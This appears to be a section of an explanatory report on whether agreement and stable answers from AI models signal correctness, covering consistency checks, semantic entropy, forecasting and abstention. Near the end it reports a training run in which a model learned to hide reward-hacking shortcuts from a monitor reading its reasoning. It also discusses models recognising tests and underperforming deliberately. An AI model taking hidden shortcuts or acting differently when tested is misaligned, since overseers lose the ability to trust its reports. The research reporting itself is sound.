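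Human experts can check a conclusion in a new way if they have access to something the models lack, such as a patient they can examine. But their training can also lead them to make the same errors as each other. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and after preserving the cells in several ways. Stegenga and Menon describe how new ways of preserving bacteria helped persuade biologists that the mesosome was an artifact rather than a real structure, even though they had seen it with several methods for years.

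It is hard to say whether people err more independently than models on average. Kohli estimates that ten human answers contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the comparison favors people because the majority of the human answers defined what was correct, so a mistake that most people made counted as the right answer. Kohli also drew the ten answers from a pool without tracking who gave them, so the estimate can't show whether people with the same training err together. A fair test would need questions whose answers don't depend on a vote and groups of experts whose training is known.

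Experts can easily lose whatever independence they have. AI agents that saw the top-rated reports largely copied the methods in them, and people also tend to move towards answers they have seen. A doctor who reads five models' diagnoses before examining the patient may repeat a mistake the models share. If the doctor writes down a diagnosis before reading theirs, agreement with the models is better evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

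## Whether a stable answer is more likely to be correct

A doctor who gets the same diagnosis from five AI models cannot tell from the agreement alone whether it is right, because the models may share a mistake. The same is true when one model gives the same diagnosis ten times, or in response to ten wordings of the question. If the diagnoses contradict each other, the doctor knows that at least one is wrong.

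### What a contradiction proves

Suppose two prompts ask the same yes-or-no question, and a model answers yes to one and no to the other. One of the answers must be wrong. If a model contradicts itself on 20% of such pairs, at least 10% of its answers are wrong. In general, if f is the share of pairs with a contradiction,

accuracy ≤ 1 − f/2.

A model that never contradicts itself (f = 0) can have any accuracy from 0 to 100%, because it can repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

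Gorbett and colleagues prove that their check for shared errors, which uses pairs of opposite claims, has the same limit. Without an answer key, the check cannot rule out that every claim both models accept is false. Swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn agreement on the truth into a shared error without changing the models' verdicts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) compares consistency checks to error-correcting codes that can detect only some errors.

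*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which tests models on software tasks, treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking and agreement as weak evidence of correctness. Its testers had accepted a faulty translation, and they found the fault only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, gave a different result.

A contradiction between two answers proves an error only if the question has one right answer and is the same in both prompts. Two different translations of a program can both work, and in a close moral dilemma, opposing recommendations may both be defensible.

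### Checking systems that nobody can grade

Contradictions are especially useful when people can't judge the answers themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Nobody can say exactly how good a difficult position is, but even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must be equally good, such as a position with no pawns and no castling possible and the same position with the board rotated.

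Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions without pawns, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. At least one rating in each of these cases was wrong, although the check can't show which. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move that, by its own ratings, cut Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero.

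The team also used an algorithm to search for bad positions, and it found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A system that passes a random check may therefore still have failures that a targeted search would find.

Fluri and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sporting record for a later year, although records can only improve, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

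Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. A trader can sell a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

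Across forecasters based on eight models, all now old, overall inconsistency had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.85 with the Brier score. The best single check tested whether

P(A) × P(B, if A happens) = P(A and B),

with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, was much less reliable. On one of the two sets of questions its correlation was slightly negative, meaning that the more inconsistent forecasters did slightly better.

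These correlations are useful for choosing a forecaster when the outcomes are years away, but less useful for judging a single forecast. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which could produce part of the correlation. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance would also pass several of the checks, even though its forecasts would be useless.

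A newer experiment shows that consistency and accuracy can be only loosely connected. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and tried several ways of making them consistent. The middle column of the table covers probabilities that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in inconsistency | Change in Brier score |
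|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a consistent set of probabilities | −100% | −2.8% |
| Use a language model without special training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −42% | −6.6% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −86% | −9.3% |

The second method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The last method left some contradictions but improved accuracy the most. Most of that improvement disappeared (−2.7% instead of −9.3%) when the model could no longer see the reasoning. A contradiction shows where to look for a mistake, but correcting the mistake requires evidence about which forecast is wrong. Training for accuracy can also make forecasts more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model only on how events turned out and found that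 its forecasts contradicted each other less.

### Error rates among stable answers

The most direct way to test whether stable answers deserve more trust is to collect many of them and count the errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) does this with 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, collected by 53 students on a graduate computer science course who asked each question 50 times. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. An answer is stable if at least 80% of the repetitions agreed on it. Ding later asked Claude models 48 of the questions, ten times each.

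| Model | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, stable answers only | Factor by which stability raises the odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 1.2 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For GPT-4.1, the odds of being right rise from 48:52 for all answers to 52:48 for stable ones, a factor of about 1.2.

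For every model in the table, a stable answer was therefore more likely to be correct, but often only slightly. Stability was least informative for the models whose answers were most often stable. GPT-4.1 gave stable answers to 77% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 to 88%, so stability could hardly separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

The absolute error rates may be too high. Ding warns that some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, and answers that the software could not read counted as errors. The models are also no longer the best available, and would make fewer mistakes on easier questions. These problems matter less for the comparison between stable answers and all answers, because they affect the error rates for both.

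Repeating a question can make a wrong answer look more reliable. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. A single run is right 30% of the time, but the majority answer from 50 runs is right less than 1% of the time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement behind wrong majorities could be explained by a model's preference for particular wrong answers. Their estimates were 81 to 93% on the science questions and 59 to 78% on competition mathematics.

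Some of the stability came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice and found that GPT-4.1 chose the same content in all three orders only 56% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained.

### Semantic entropy and a second model's surprise

Counting matching answers works for multiple-choice questions, but free text can say the same thing in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in *Nature* in 2024 to detect false statements by language models, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. The method asks a model the same question several times, and a second program then puts "1648" and "The treaty dates from 1648" in the same group. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i,

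semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all ten answers about a treaty give the same year, the entropy is 0. If seven give one year, two give another and one gives a third, it is 0.80. A model that gives the same wrong year every time also scores 0, so the method can't catch this kind of error.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried to catch them with a second model. This model only has to read the first model's answer, and the software records how improbable each token is according to its predictions. The paper compares this measure with semantic entropy and with checking whether the second model gives the same answer. The table shows each method's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.50.

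| Warning sign | General multiple choice | Trivia | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The 0.90 is partly due to the second model being more accurate in some pairs. The table includes only pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, and some of the second models solved far more of the arithmetic problems than the first. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

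The second model's surprise stops working as a signal when that model makes the same mistakes as the first. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85 for that pair, so neither signal can replace the other.

### Declining to answer

Even a weak warning sign can be useful if the system is allowed not to answer. The simplest rule is to answer only when enough runs agree, and otherwise abstain or ask a person. Requiring more agreement usually means fewer errors but also fewer answers. Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

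With a threshold of 80% agreement, GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning would answer 59% of Ding's science questions, and its error rate would fall from 42% to 28%. GPT-4.1 would answer 77%, and its error rate would fall only from 52% to 48%. Raising the threshold further would not remove every error, because on several questions every student who asked got the same wrong answer in all 50 repetitions.

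Whether to answer also depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer does E units of harm, no answer does A units, and the answer is right with probability p, then answering is better when

(1 − p) × E < A.

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as harmful as no diagnosis, p has to be above 90%. None of the stable answers in the first table of error rates reach that level, although stable answers to easier questions might. To find out, someone has to measure the error rate on questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the system will face, because the percentage of runs that agree is not the probability of being right.

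Ding simulated sending the questions on which smaller models abstained to GPT-4.1, which was more consistent but not more accurate. This gave 36% accuracy at best, compared with 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini on every question. Agreement was more useful for saving money, since stopping as soon as the answers agreed used 60% fewer runs on average, with no increase in errors.

### Claims that survive reanalysis and claims that replicate

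In science, the counterpart of a stable answer is a finding that several analysts confirm with the same data. Aczel and colleagues' project tested published claims this way, and its companion study on replication applied a further test, using new data.

The overall success rates don't show whether the same claims pass both tests. Suppose both rates applied to a single set of 100 claims. Then 80 would be robust by the majority standard, 55 would replicate, and between 35 and 55 would do both. If 55 did both, 69% of the robust claims would replicate and none of the other 20 would. If only 35 did both, 44% of the robust claims would replicate, as would all of the other 20. Measuring how well robustness predicts replication requires testing the same claims both ways.

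The link between stability and correctness is probably imperfect in both directions. A chance difference between the two groups of pupils affects all twelve analyses of the reading course, so only a trial with new pupils would reveal it. A course that really adds three points could also easily produce a fragile result with 80 pupils and a clear one with 800.

Repeating or rewording a question for an AI system is closer to reanalysis than to replication, because it gives the model no new evidence.

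### Models that learn to pass the check

Checking a dataset does not change it, so the 80 reading scores stay the same however many analyses the school runs. But developers can train a model to give consistent answers, and the model may then pass a consistency check without being right more often.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, such as "I believe the answer is B". The target is the model's own answer without the cue, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that this training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's opinion or comply with requests disguised to get around its rules.

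Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined the effects of such training in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small, old models with four methods, then gave them hints that named either the right option or a wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of hint by about the same amount. That can be reasonable, since a hint without reasons is weak evidence. But a user who suggests an answer sometimes knows more than the model, and the training didn't teach these models to tell good hints from bad ones.

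The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. One training method removed 82% of the harm from wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the harm from those placed after them. Someone who tested only the trained position would wrongly conclude that the model resists hints in general. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent, but acknowledges that consistency training can amplify the tendency to agree with users, as it did in experiments on models built to have that tendency.

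Training for consistency can also make errors harder to detect with consistency checks. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from models' internal activity. When the classifiers were trained on only one claim from each pair of opposites, contradictions exposed 20 to 98% of the mistakes that two classifiers shared, depending on the dataset. Training on both claims lowered the range to 5 to 77%. The classifiers had learned to accept one claim and reject the other, so more of their mistakes were consistent wrong answers.

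Google had a similar experience with a different check, reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it is taking shortcuts to get a good score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

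This was a small run that Google did not use for any product. But in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. After such training, if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, that is weaker evidence that the model took none. Likewise, the absence of contradictions means less if developers have trained a model to avoid them.

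A model might also recognize a test and behave differently outside it. Google considers this possibility in its safety assessment, and also that a model might deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Rewording a test question 48 times offers little protection, because all 48 versions may still look like a test, as the altered versions of the insider-trading scenario may have. Testers can reduce the risk by writing new scenarios and comparing the results with the model's behavior in ordinary use.

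### Conclusions that can be checked directly

For some conclusions, stability hardly matters because there is a better test. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The statement implies that no efficient method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a matrix quantity defined much like the determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows logically from what came before.

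Once Lean accepts an AI system's proof, the theorem is proved even if 999 further runs fail to find a proof, and further successes would add almost no certainty. The main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement in Lean correctly expresses VP ≠ VNP. A mathematician can check this by reading the definitions, but more runs from the same formal statement can't settle it.

Other conclusions can be checked only partly or only later. Tests can show that a program works on the cases they cover, so how far to trust the program depends on how good the tests are. Rerunning an AI analyst's code confirms the arithmetic but not the analytic choices. Forecasts are easy to check, but only after the event.
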